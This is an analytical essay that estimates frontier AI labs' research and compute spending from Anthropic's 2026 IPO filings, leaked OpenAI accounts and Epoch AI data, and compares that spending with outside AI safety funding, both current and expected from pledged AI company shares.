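Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, about three times as much as in 2024, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). That was 58% of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.95 billion on compute.

This bill covers both research and running Claude for customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) separates the two by subtraction:

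- all compute and infrastructure: $8.95 billion
- serving paying customers: $2.38 billion
- free access to Claude, at most: $0.64 billion
- training, research and internal use, at least: 8.95 − 2.38 − 0.64 = $5.93 billion

The last figure is an estimate because Anthropic runs its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides them. The figure also covers more than research. Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), and some of that code presumably runs products rather than experiments.

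The first amendment, filed on 2 November, added the third quarter. Anthropic's compute costs for the nine months to September were $18.81 billion. Subtracting the first half leaves $9.86 billion for the third quarter, which is more than the previous two quarters together and in line with the "nearly $10 billion" in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that about $5.0 billion of this was for compute rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity booked years ahead. These interim figures are unaudited.

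Research may have taken a smaller share of the third-quarter bill than of the first-half one. Anthropic rents short-term compute when demand outruns its capacity, so much of the $5.0 billion may have gone to customers. Two assumptions give a plausible range for the quarter:

- Research took 66% of the bill, as in the first half: 9.86 × 0.66 = $6.5 billion.
- All the short-term compute served customers, and research took 66% of the rest: 4.86 × 0.66 = $3.2 billion.

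If Anthropic spends as much on research compute in the fourth quarter of 2026 as in the third, its total for the year will be between $12 billion (5.9 + 3.2 + 3.2) and $19 billion (5.9 + 6.5 + 6.5).

The research and development expense in the accounts is larger than this because it also includes researchers' pay. Published margins give an upper limit. After serving costs, partner fees and marketing, Anthropic had $10.75 billion left, about 66% of its first-half revenue of $16.29 billion. It still made an operating loss of $0.69 billion, so it must have spent about $11.4 billion on research, development and administration combined. Its research and development expense for the half-year was therefore between $5.9 billion and $11.4 billion.

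Total operating expenses are a poor measure of frontier AI spending because they can include non-cash charges. Anthropic's rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), but $2.0 billion of the third-quarter figure was a non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity.

### OpenAI's leaked accounts

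OpenAI's costs for 2025 were about $34 billion, including roughly $19 billion for research and development and almost $6 billion for sales and marketing. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) takes these numbers from the Financial Times. They come from audited accounts, but OpenAI did not publish them. The independent journalist Ed Zitron shared them with the newspaper, and people familiar with the matter confirmed them.

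Estimates of OpenAI's computing bill make the $19 billion plausible. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which was therefore about $16.7 billion. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving users, so research compute came to about $8.3 billion, close to the $9 billion or so that Epoch AI had projected earlier. The remaining $10 billion or so of research and development spending presumably went mostly to staff, including any pay in shares.

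For 2026, an even split of $50 billion would give $25 billion of research compute. If growing use of ChatGPT reduced research's share to 40%, research compute would be $20 billion.

### How compute divides between research and serving

The even split at OpenAI is not a general rule. The table shows research compute as a share of research and serving compute combined. The OpenAI figure for 2024 comes from press reports that Epoch AI collected: $3 billion for training, $1 billion for research and $1.8 billion for serving. The figures for Anthropic in 2025 and for two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, are calculated from a separate Epoch AI breakdown. Both Chinese companies went public in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts.

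| Company | Period | Research share | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 69% | Leaked |
| OpenAI | 2025 | About 50% | Estimated from reported figures |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 60% | Leaked, before the prospectus |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | At least 66% | Estimated from the prospectus |
| MiniMax | First three quarters of 2025 | 79% | Company filing |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | 95% | Company filing |

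A lab with few customers, such as Z.ai, which had revenue of only $27 million in the half-year, naturally spends most of its compute on research. But the research share doesn't necessarily shrink as a lab gains customers. Anthropic's research share was at least 51% in the first half of 2025 and at least 66% a year later, although its revenue grew fourteenfold. The company was earning far more from each dollar of compute, so the cost of serving customers grew much more slowly than revenue.

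The leaked numbers for Anthropic were too low. Epoch AI used them to estimate expenses of $9.7 billion, including $6.8 billion for compute. The prospectus reported $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute. Epoch AI based its total on a projected loss that excluded depreciation and some other costs, which probably explains part of the difference.

AI companies also spend much more on research compute than on training any one model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list the work that precedes a final run: running experiments at various scales, generating synthetic data, testing which ideas work, and training unreleased models. Adding up the published training costs of well-known models would therefore miss most of a lab's research budget.

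### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, do not report their frontier labs' spending separately, and their company-wide research spending includes a great deal of other engineering. Epoch AI instead estimates the labs' computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

Converting chip counts into dollars requires a yearly cost per chip, which can be calculated for the two labs with known bills. OpenAI's $16.7 billion bill for 2025, divided by the 1.743 million H100 equivalents it used at the end of that year, comes to about $9,600 per H100 equivalent. Anthropic's $7.33 billion, divided by 1.19 million, comes to about $6,200.

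| Lab | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Compute cost for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | $9.8–15.2 billion |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | $6.2–9.6 billion |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | $3.8–5.9 billion |
| **Total** | **3,194,000** | | **$19.8–30.7 billion** |

If these labs used half of their compute for research, as OpenAI did, they spent $10–15 billion on research compute in 2025. This is a rough estimate. Google and Meta own their machines and don't pay a cloud provider's profit margin, so their real cost may be lower. The number of chips also grew during the year, and Epoch AI's estimate for DeepMind alone ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million chips.

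### A cautious total

The next table combines the five labs' spending for 2026, in billions of dollars. The low column counts only compute and assumes no growth at the three labs without published figures. The high column adds other research costs and assumes that those three labs doubled their compute.

| Lab | Low | High | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 | 35 | 40% of $50 billion; or half of it plus $10 billion of other research costs, as in 2025 |
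| Anthropic | 12 | 30 | Low estimate of research compute; or the high estimate plus $11 billion of other costs |
| DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI | 10 | 31 | Low estimate for 2025; or twice the high estimate |
| **Total** | **42** | **96** | |

Anthropic's $11 billion is twice the $5.5 billion left in its first-half accounts for administration and non-compute research costs. Because it includes administration, it somewhat overstates research spending.

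About $40 billion is a conservative estimate of frontier research spending in 2026. It leaves out the salaries of several thousand highly paid people, every Chinese lab, and the models that Amazon and Microsoft develop themselves. The weakest part of the estimate is OpenAI's $20 billion, which depends on a spending commitment and an assumed research share. The same compute-only method gives about $22 billion for 2025: $8.3 billion for OpenAI, $4.1 billion for Anthropic and $9.9 billion for the others.

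### What the labs spend on safety

Part of this research money pays for safety work inside the labs, but no lab publishes a figure that outsiders accept. Accounting rules require a company to report its total research and development spending, but not safety spending separately. Anthropic uses a shared pool of chips, so outsiders can't tell how much goes to research in general.

Headcounts are the most common substitute for spending figures. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), so 1% of its staff is about 53 people. Deciding whom to include is difficult. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that the group working there on the long-term safety of very powerful AI had shrunk from about 30 people to 16. His count relied on his own view of which jobs belonged to the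 group. A count that included everyone working on content filters, security or misuse would have been much higher.

Headcounts also leave out computing, which can cost more than the staff. Suppose a lab has 5,300 employees and a research computing bill of $12 billion, and 5% of the employees work on safety at $1 million each. The safety staff cost $265 million. If they use 2% of the computing, that adds $240 million, for a total of about $505 million. If the same staff use 10%, that adds $1.2 billion, for a total of nearly $1.5 billion. These percentages are invented, and nobody outside the labs knows the real ones.

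In July 2023 OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety. It said it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team responsible never received that much, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the share would have shrunk fast as the company's total compute grew. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023. A fifth of that, 20,600, is 1.2% of what the company used two years later.

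A lab that wanted to publish an honest safety budget would still have to decide how to classify work that serves both safety and commercial purposes. Training a model to follow instructions is the clearest example. A newly trained language model continues text and may not do what a user wants. Developers change this by showing it examples of good answers, having people or other models compare its responses, and training it to produce more of the preferred kind. The resulting model is less likely to help with a dangerous request and, because it follows instructions, far more useful to paying customers.

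The lab could reasonably report such a project in several ways. If the training costs $500 million and a tenth of the examples concern dangerous requests, its safety cost could be:

- $500 million, because the whole process makes the model behave as its developers intend;
- $50 million, for the examples about dangerous requests;
- zero, because the company could not sell the model without this training.

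A better test is whether the lab would have skipped the expense if it cared only about revenue. Research on whether a model hides its aims from its developers would probably count as safety spending under this test. Filters that block help with biological weapons might count too, although they also protect the company from lawsuits and bad publicity. The test requires guessing what a purely commercial lab would do, so a company and its critics could get very different totals from the same accounts.

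Safety rules can also raise this spending without making it more visible. Anthropic warns in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Rijo describes meeting that definition as a trigger for extra safety rules. Spending on any resulting tests and security measures would be reported only as part of the company's general expenses. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the prominent AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to pay real costs for safety. If he is right, the prospectus, which is written for investors, may make the company's safety effort look smaller than it is.

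### The hyperscalers' capital expenditure

Research spending covers only a small part of what the industry invests. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital expenditure in 2025. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) put the hyperscalers' expected total for 2026 at nearly $700 billion. After the first-quarter results, the Financial Times counted $725 billion in plans for the four companies, some of which have since raised them. Fitzgerald's figures, from the third quarter, have a midpoint of $730 billion, 78% more than the 2025 total.

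Capex will be higher in 2027 if the trend continues. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from June, finds that hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. That is growth of about 59% a year, and another year at that rate would take capex from $730 billion to about $1.16 trillion. This figure is an extrapolation, not the companies' own guidance, and financing limits may slow their spending. Epoch AI found in June that the capex of these four companies and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or use up savings to keep building at the same pace.

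**Spreading the cost over several years.** The yearly cost of $85–116 billion calculated earlier depends on servers lasting six years. If new generations of chips make them obsolete after four, the yearly cost for every $100 of capex becomes:

- servers and networking: $65 ÷ 4 = $16.25
- data centres, as before: $0.88 to $5.00
- together: about $17 to $21

The $730 billion would then add $125–155 billion a year, for a shorter period.

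Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre needs $38 billion in upfront capital spending and $0.9 billion a year to run. If its servers last six years and its mix of assets matches Alphabet's, depreciation is $4.5–6.0 billion a year, which brings the annual cost to $5.4–6.9 billion. Counting the whole $38 billion as one year's cost would overstate the annual cost by a factor of five to seven.

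The four companies' total costs in 2026 also include older equipment. Assets bought in 2025 add $48–65 billion to 2026 costs, in their second year. If purchases are spread evenly through 2026, the new assets are in use for half the year on average and add about $43–58 billion. Together, these two years of investment account for $91–123 billion of the companies' 2026 costs, excluding assets bought before 2025.

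Not all hyperscaler spending serves frontier AI, because these companies also build for online shops, email and ordinary cloud customers. Some of the money also goes to power contracts, leases for future capacity and the upkeep of existing systems, as Axios notes, so it adds no chips this year. The companies do not publish a common figure for AI's share of their spending. Much of the world's AI compute is also used outside the top labs, according to Epoch AI. It runs other companies' models, recommends videos and selects advertisements.

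An example shows how much these steps can remove. It assumes that 75% of the capex serves AI, that frontier labs use 40% of that part, and that they devote half of their share to research:

- yearly cost of the 2026 capex: $85–116 billion
- the part that serves AI: $64–87 billion
- the part that frontier labs use: $26–35 billion
- the part that goes to their research: $13–17 billion

The last line is about 2% of the $730 billion. All three percentages are assumptions, and the 40% is the most uncertain. If frontier labs use 60% instead, the last line would be $19–26 billion.

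Adding frontier labs' spending to hyperscalers' capex would count some money twice, because the labs pay hyperscalers for machines already included in that capex. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing to Anthropic, resell Claude and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

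Adding the four companies' $730 billion of capex, OpenAI's $50 billion of compute and Anthropic's roughly $29 billion would give about $809 billion. Much of the labs' $79 billion pays for the same data centres as the capex, but not all of it, because the labs also rent from companies outside the four, such as Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI. Correcting the total would require knowing what each lab pays each supplier, and the labs do not publish all of these payments.

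Listing the labs' bills separately from the capex avoids the problem, and the cautious $40 billion figure includes only the labs' bills. That figure also avoids counting SpaceXAI's machines twice when Anthropic rents them, because Epoch AI assigns chips to the lab that uses them, not the owner.

### Purchase commitments

Anthropic has promised to spend about $895.4 billion, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure. This is the largest number in its accounts and the easiest to misuse, because the payments are spread over many years. CNN Chile reports that about $69.8 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

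| Period | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $447.9 billion | $30 billion |
| **Total** | **$895.4 billion** | |

Anthropic will probably sign more contracts before 2030, so the low average after that year does not mean it expects to shrink. At its third-quarter pace, the company was spending about $39 billion a year on compute. Treating $895 billion as a year's spending would overstate that rate by a factor of 23. Much of the capacity will serve customers, so even the yearly averages are not research budgets.

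Other published totals for Anthropic are lower. In September, Reuters reported $518 billion from a confidential draft of the prospectus, about 80% of which Anthropic could not cancel or had to pay regardless of use. In October, MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion from the contracts described in the public filing, combining minimum payments with spending that may never happen. The $895.4 billion is the best current figure because it comes from Anthropic itself and includes contracts signed after September. The amounts change quickly, however. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion in the first filing to $121.3 billion in the amendment a week later.

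Some of the contracts are much more binding than others. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon minimum sums even if it doesn't use the computing, and it can leave only if the supplier seriously breaks the contract. Its agreement with SpaceXAI is worth up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice at the end of that March, it would owe roughly another $9 billion for the notice period, and most of the $120.5 billion would never be spent.

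At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover the payments due by September 2027 about twice over. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 801 million new shares at $70–78 each, which would raise about $59 billion before fees at the midpoint. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the first thing that stops frontier labs from adding compute. However, Anthropic's larger payments from late 2027 onwards depend on revenue it has not yet earned or on investors willing to cover the difference.

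## Calculating the ratio, now and under planned giving

Outside funders expect to commit about $1.94 billion to AI safety in 2026: $1.85 billion from philanthropy and $90 million from the British and American governments. They will probably pay out less during the year, about $1.06–1.45 billion if Coefficient Giving spreads each grant over three years. The lower end of that range uses the cautious philanthropic total. These sums equal between 0.15% and 16% of company spending, depending on which spending is counted.

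### Ratios for 2026

In the table, the low end of each range divides the smallest numerator by the largest denominator, and the high end does the reverse.

| Company spending in 2026 | Amount | Commitments as a share | Payments as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of the four hyperscalers | $730 billion | 0.27% | 0.15–0.20% |
| Yearly cost of that capex | $85–116 billion | 1.7–2.3% | 0.9–1.7% |
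| Research spending of five frontier labs | $42–96 billion | 2.0–4.6% | 1.1–3.5% |
| Anthropic's research compute | $12–19 billion | 10–16% | 6–12% |

The capex ratio compares safety funding with a year's capital spending. It is the smallest of the four ratios and the easiest to quote, but it sets a year of grants, mostly for salaries, against buildings that may last 40 years. Using the yearly cost of the assets corrects for that, but this figure still includes machines used to recommend videos or run online shops.

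The research ratio is the best for most purposes because both figures cover yearly spending on working out how advanced AI behaves and what it can do. Outside funders commit between two and five cents to safety for every dollar the five labs spend on research.

The Anthropic ratio means that outside funders' entire 2026 commitments could pay for five to eight weeks of Anthropic's research computing.

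A fifth ratio, outside safety funding to the labs' own safety spending, would show who pays for most safety work. No lab publishes its safety spending, but the research row gives a break-even point. If the labs devote more than 1.1–3.5% of their research budgets to safety, they outspend the outside funders. The invented lab described earlier spent at least $505 million on safety, and two or three labs like it would together outspend the outside funders. Outsiders may well be paying for less than half of all safety work, though nobody outside the companies can confirm this.

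### The trend from 2025 to 2026

Philanthropic safety funding is growing faster than capex, but the dollar gap between them keeps widening. The table leaves out government money because it hardly affects the trend. CAISI's budget stayed at $10 million, and AISI's fell slightly.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic commitments | $0.57 billion | $1.85 billion | 3.3 times |
| Hyperscaler capex | $410 billion | $730 billion | 1.8 times |
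| Commitments as a share of capex | 0.14% | 0.25% | 1.8 times |
| Difference in dollars | $409 billion | $728 billion | 1.8 times |

The $320 billion increase in capex alone is more than 170 times 2026's total philanthropic commitments. Philanthropists could not plausibly give enough to stop the dollar gap from growing while capex rises at this pace.

The growth in commitments partly reflects a few very large multi-year grants, so the rise in share might disappear once the payments are spread out. For Coefficient alone, splitting each year's commitments into two equal payments gives $260 million in 2025 and $676 million in 2026, a 2.6-fold increase.

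A stricter test spreads every funder's commitments over three years and uses the cautious total for 2026, so it requires figures for 2023 and 2024. In 2024 Coefficient committed $168 million and SFF gave $41 million, according to Manifund, while Longview directed less than $30 million. Adding a little for smaller funders brings the 2024 total to about $250 million. Using the same total for 2023 probably overstates that year's funding, which makes any growth harder to detect.

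- payments in 2025: ($250 million + $250 million + $508 million) ÷ 3 = $336 million
- payments in 2026: ($250 million + $508 million + $1,467 million) ÷ 3 = $742 million

Payments still grow 2.2 times, and their share of capex rises from 0.08% to 0.10%. This is a much smaller increase than in the share based on commitments, which nearly doubles.

The ratio of outside safety payments to the labs' spending on research compute could have risen or fallen between 2025 and 2026. The payments grow 2.2 times. The cautious estimate of research compute grows 1.9 times, from about $22 billion to $42 billion, but it assumes no growth at Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. If those three doubled their compute, and the higher estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are right, the 2026 figure is $64 billion, which is 2.9 times the 2025 figure, and the ratio would have fallen.

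### Two published ratios

Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that Anthropic's charitable commitments equal nearly a quarter of the $617 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025. The calculation starts with an estimate by the news site TechCrunch, which used a price of about $95 a share to value the shares in Anthropic's benefit fund at some $80 billion, employees' pledges at $23 billion and the company's matching gifts at $53 billion. Canelakes repriced the total at $87.64, the closing price on 23 November 2026, and got $144 billion.

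This compares assets with a yearly flow, the same mistake as comparing a donor's fortune with a year of capex. It also combines a share price from November 2026 with donations from 2025. If the owners paid out 10% of the $144 billion each year, that would be $14.4 billion a year, or 2.3% of American giving. At 5% it would be 1.2%. Canelakes explains that the money will arrive slowly, but a reader who remembers only the ratio will expect ten or twenty times too much each year.

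The other example is the "31× capital wave" claimed in PierreChuzeville's model of future safety funding. The model divides the $6.84 billion that new donors might offer for AI safety in 2028 by a 2025 baseline of $0.22 billion. But Coefficient alone committed $351 million in 2025. Dividing instead by Manifund's total for that year, $566 million, lowers the multiple from 31 to 12, and dividing by the $1.85 billion expected for 2026 lowers it to 3.7.

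Part of the difference may come from definitions, since the model covers only "strict AI safety". But the post departs from that definition when it describes the $0.22 billion as total 2025 funding and concludes that one percentage point of Anthropic, worth $326 million a year to safety in the model, can exceed "the entire present-day field". On Manifund's count, $326 million would be 58% of the field in 2025 and 18% in 2026. The two sides of the ratio also cover different donors. The 2028 figure includes only the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders, who provided almost none of the money in 2025, and leaves out the funders who provided nearly all of it.

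### Anthropic's listing

Much of the expected new money depended on Anthropic selling shares to the public, which it did on 18 November 2026. The company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70–78. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion fully diluted (counting shares it may still have to issue, for example to employees). Technology companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought another $26 billion of shares privately, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026).

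The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and reached $115. They closed that day at $97.17 and two sessions later at $87.64, 5.6% above the offer price.

OpenAI has not listed its shares and may do so in 2027.

### The shares set aside for giving

Four pools of shares could pay for future giving. The table prices the Anthropic pools at $87.64 a share and bases the OpenAI stake's value on the company's May 2026 valuation.

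| Pool | Size | Value | When money could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI | $220 billion | Already making grants |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | 80% of their equity | $118 billion | Mostly by November 2027 |
| Anthropic employees' pledges and company match | About 800 million shares | $70 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 847 million shares | $74 billion | No timetable |
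| **Total** | | **$482 billion** | |

Published values for the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI differ because they use different valuations of the company. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) put the stake at about $220 billion in May. Five months later, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) put it at $130 billion, which implies a valuation of $500 billion for OpenAI that is probably out of date. OpenAI is now reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which would make the stake worth $325 billion.

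Anthropic's seven cofounders own about 10% of the company and have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings. The prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so no court could enforce them, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. A lock-up bars the founders from selling their shares for up to 365 days after a listing, although they can sell a portion after about 180 days.

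Whether these gifts would count as outside money depends on who chooses the recipients. The founders run Anthropic, and a company they set up together holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's prospectus. A grant that a founder chooses personally is therefore directed by an AI company's management, even though the money is the founder's own. Money given to an independent grantmaker that picks the recipients clearly counts as outside.

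About half of Anthropic's staff have joined a programme in which the company matches the shares they donate, at three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports that the company has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. TechCrunch's estimates imply an average match of about 2.3 to one.

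Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares before spring 2027. Some will then use donor-advised funds, accounts that let a donor take the tax deduction at the start and recommend grants over time. American law does not require these funds to pay out anything in a given year.

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced in October that the company would put 5% of its shares into the Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the baseline is the $83 offer price, as TechCrunch reported, the next increase becomes possible near $124.50 a share.

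The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so its grants are money from inside the labs unless the governance rules, which Anthropic has yet to publish, let someone else decide where the money goes. The fund may also do little for AI safety. Anthropic plans to keep its safety research in the main company, and the possible uses it mentions for the fund include large donations to traditional nonprofits, direct payments to groups of people and help for workers.

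Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares would go to public purposes once the fund is included. The separate figures add up to about 18%: 5% for the fund, 8% for the founders, and a little under 5% for the employees and the match. But only the founders' and employees' shares, about 13% of the company, are likely to become outside money.

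### From assets to yearly giving

Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, puts the assets at $370 billion and giving at $37–100 billion a year. To give that much, the owners would have to pay out 10–27% of the assets annually.

Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, uses the lower end of that range. He told Smith to expect "$40-ish billion" a year if donors spend 10% of their assets and both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Only Anthropic has gone public. The sum covers every cause, including global health, animal welfare and science. Berger compares it with total American philanthropy, which is valid because both are yearly amounts. The $40 billion is equal to 6.5% of the $617 billion total.

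He was more cautious in a public discussion that Asterisk published as *What should we do about all this AI money?*, where he called both the value of the assets and the payout rate "highly uncertain". In the same discussion, Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, argued that 10% could be far too high. He said that in earlier waves of new wealth, even the wealthy gave only about 1% or 1.5% a year, despite very public efforts to move private fortunes into philanthropy. American private foundations must pay out 5% a year.

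Berger replied that donor-advised funds pay out around 20% on average. Reich accepted that the industry reports 15–20% but pointed out that it publishes no figures for individual funds. The average could be that high even if some donors give nothing for decades, because others empty their accounts within a few years.

Reich also thought the estimate could be too low, because donors who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have little reason to save money for later. The historian Benjamin Soskis likewise expects AI wealth to bring more urgency, though he finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. There is no record yet of how Anthropic's donors behave when they can sell freely, so the payout rate remains a guess.

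PierreChuzeville's model goes one step further and estimates how much would reach AI safety. It starts with $221.5 billion at the OpenAI Foundation and $78.3 billion from Anthropic's founders. It then removes the shares that the owners cannot yet sell, the money they would keep invested and the giving that would go to other causes. What remains in the base case for 2028 is:

- OpenAI Foundation: $3.17 billion, or 1.4% of its assets
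- Anthropic's founders: $3.68 billion, or 4.7% of theirs

The founders have a much smaller pool but provide more than half of the money, because the model assumes that they will sell, give and choose AI safety at higher combined rates. Funding jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, when the model assumes both pools become easy to sell, and then stays almost flat. OpenAI's listing date is still open, so a more gradual rise is at least as likely.

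### A low and a high case

Two worked cases show the range of plausible outcomes. Both describe a year around 2028, when the lock-ups will have ended and, if Coefficient keeps committing $1 billion a year, its payments would have caught up with its commitments. Neither case counts money from the Public Benefit Fund, because Anthropic controls it.

The low case uses half of Anthropic's offer price, the lowest published value for the OpenAI stake and Reich's 1.5%. The high case uses one and a half times Anthropic's offer price, a $1.25 trillion valuation of OpenAI and Berger's 10%.

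There is hardly any evidence on how donors will divide their giving between causes. For the OpenAI Foundation, both cases use 13%, because it was preparing $130 million of AI resilience grants when its one-year target for all giving was $1 billion. This is a high estimate, since only part of AI resilience is AI safety. For Anthropic's donors, the high case uses 50%, roughly AI safety's share of what Coefficient expects to give in 2026. The low case uses 10%, which is an assumption.

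| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic share price | $41.50 | $124.50 |
| Founders' pledges | $56 billion | $168 billion |
| Employees' pledges and match | $33 billion | $100 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | $130 billion | $325 billion |
| Paid out per year | 1.5% | 10% |
| Safety's share, Anthropic donors | 10% | 50% |
| Safety's share, OpenAI Foundation | 13% | 13% |
| **Safety money from AI shares, per year** | **$0.39 billion** | **$17.6 billion** |
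| Other philanthropy and governments | $1.69 billion | $1.69 billion |
| **Total outside safety money** | **$2.08 billion** | **$19.3 billion** |

In the high case, for example, the founders' part is $168 billion × 10% × 50% = $8.4 billion.

The high case yields 45 times as much new money as the low one. For Anthropic's donors alone, the difference is a factor of 100. The share price accounts for a factor of only three, the payout rate for almost seven, and the choice of cause for five. What donors do with their shares therefore matters more for predicting safety budgets than the daily price.

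The denominator, company spending, also changes. Investors who value AI companies highly also tend to finance more data centres, so the low case should be paired with flat company spending and the high case with rapid growth. If capex kept growing at the recent 59% a year, it would reach about $1.85 trillion in 2028. Research spending would reach $106–243 billion if it grew at the same rate.

| Outside safety money as a share of | 2026 commitments | Low case | High case |
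|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler capex | 0.27% | 0.28% | 1.04% |
| Frontier research spending | 2.0–4.6% | 2.2–5.0% | 8–18% |

In the low case, the listing of the most valuable AI start-up would barely change the ratio. In the high case, outside funders would have roughly four times today's share of both totals, but still only about $1 for every $100 the hyperscalers invest. The high case assumes that the field could find ways to spend the money.

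The outcome could fall below the low case if the founders withdrew their pledges or if a market crash led existing funders to cut their budgets. The table assumes that existing funders will keep giving as much as in 2026.

### Dependence on AI valuations

About 13% of the outside money committed in 2026 comes from the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is mainly AI company shares. The share from such funders is 19% in the low case and 91% in the high case. The more money the new donors provide, the more the field's budget will depend on the market value of the companies it is supposed to watch. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes independent scrutiny as becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", a derivative being a financial contract whose value depends on the price of something else.

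Recent share prices show how strong the effect could be. In October, Sataua (2026) based the estimate in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* on the last price private investors had paid. Less than a month later, the same pledge was worth $112 billion at the offer price, although the founders had not promised any more shares.

Together, the founders' and employees' pools hold about 2.15 billion shares, including the match. The share price fell by $23.86 between the first trade on 19 November and the close on 23 November, which reduced the pools' value by about $51 billion. That would remove $77 million a year from safety funding under the low case's assumptions about payout and causes, and $2.6 billion a year under the high case's. The larger figure is more than all outside funders are committing in 2026.

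Money could disappear when the field needs it most. A serious accident at an AI company could create a sudden demand for independent investigations while lowering the company's share price, which would shrink the budgets that pay for those investigations. Safety groups already lost one large source of money when FTX went bankrupt.

The other danger is that the pledges could influence what donors and grantees are willing to support. If a new law reduced Anthropic's value by 10%, the founders' pledges would be worth about $12 billion less. A nonprofit hoping for some of that money has a reason not to campaign for the law, even if nobody at Anthropic asks it to keep quiet. There is no direct evidence yet that this has happened, and some donors may value a critic more for being willing to cost them money.

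Holding shares in two companies gives limited protection, because a general loss of confidence in AI would lower the value of both Anthropic and OpenAI. If OpenAI instead lost customers to Anthropic, gains in one pool could partly offset losses in the other.

Donors can reduce the dependence by selling their shares and buying other assets, or by giving the shares away. By default, Coefficient donates its AI and biosecurity shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Manifund reports that these investments could reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. The charity then carries the risk that the shares fall, so Coefficient can support a strict AI law without reducing its own budget.

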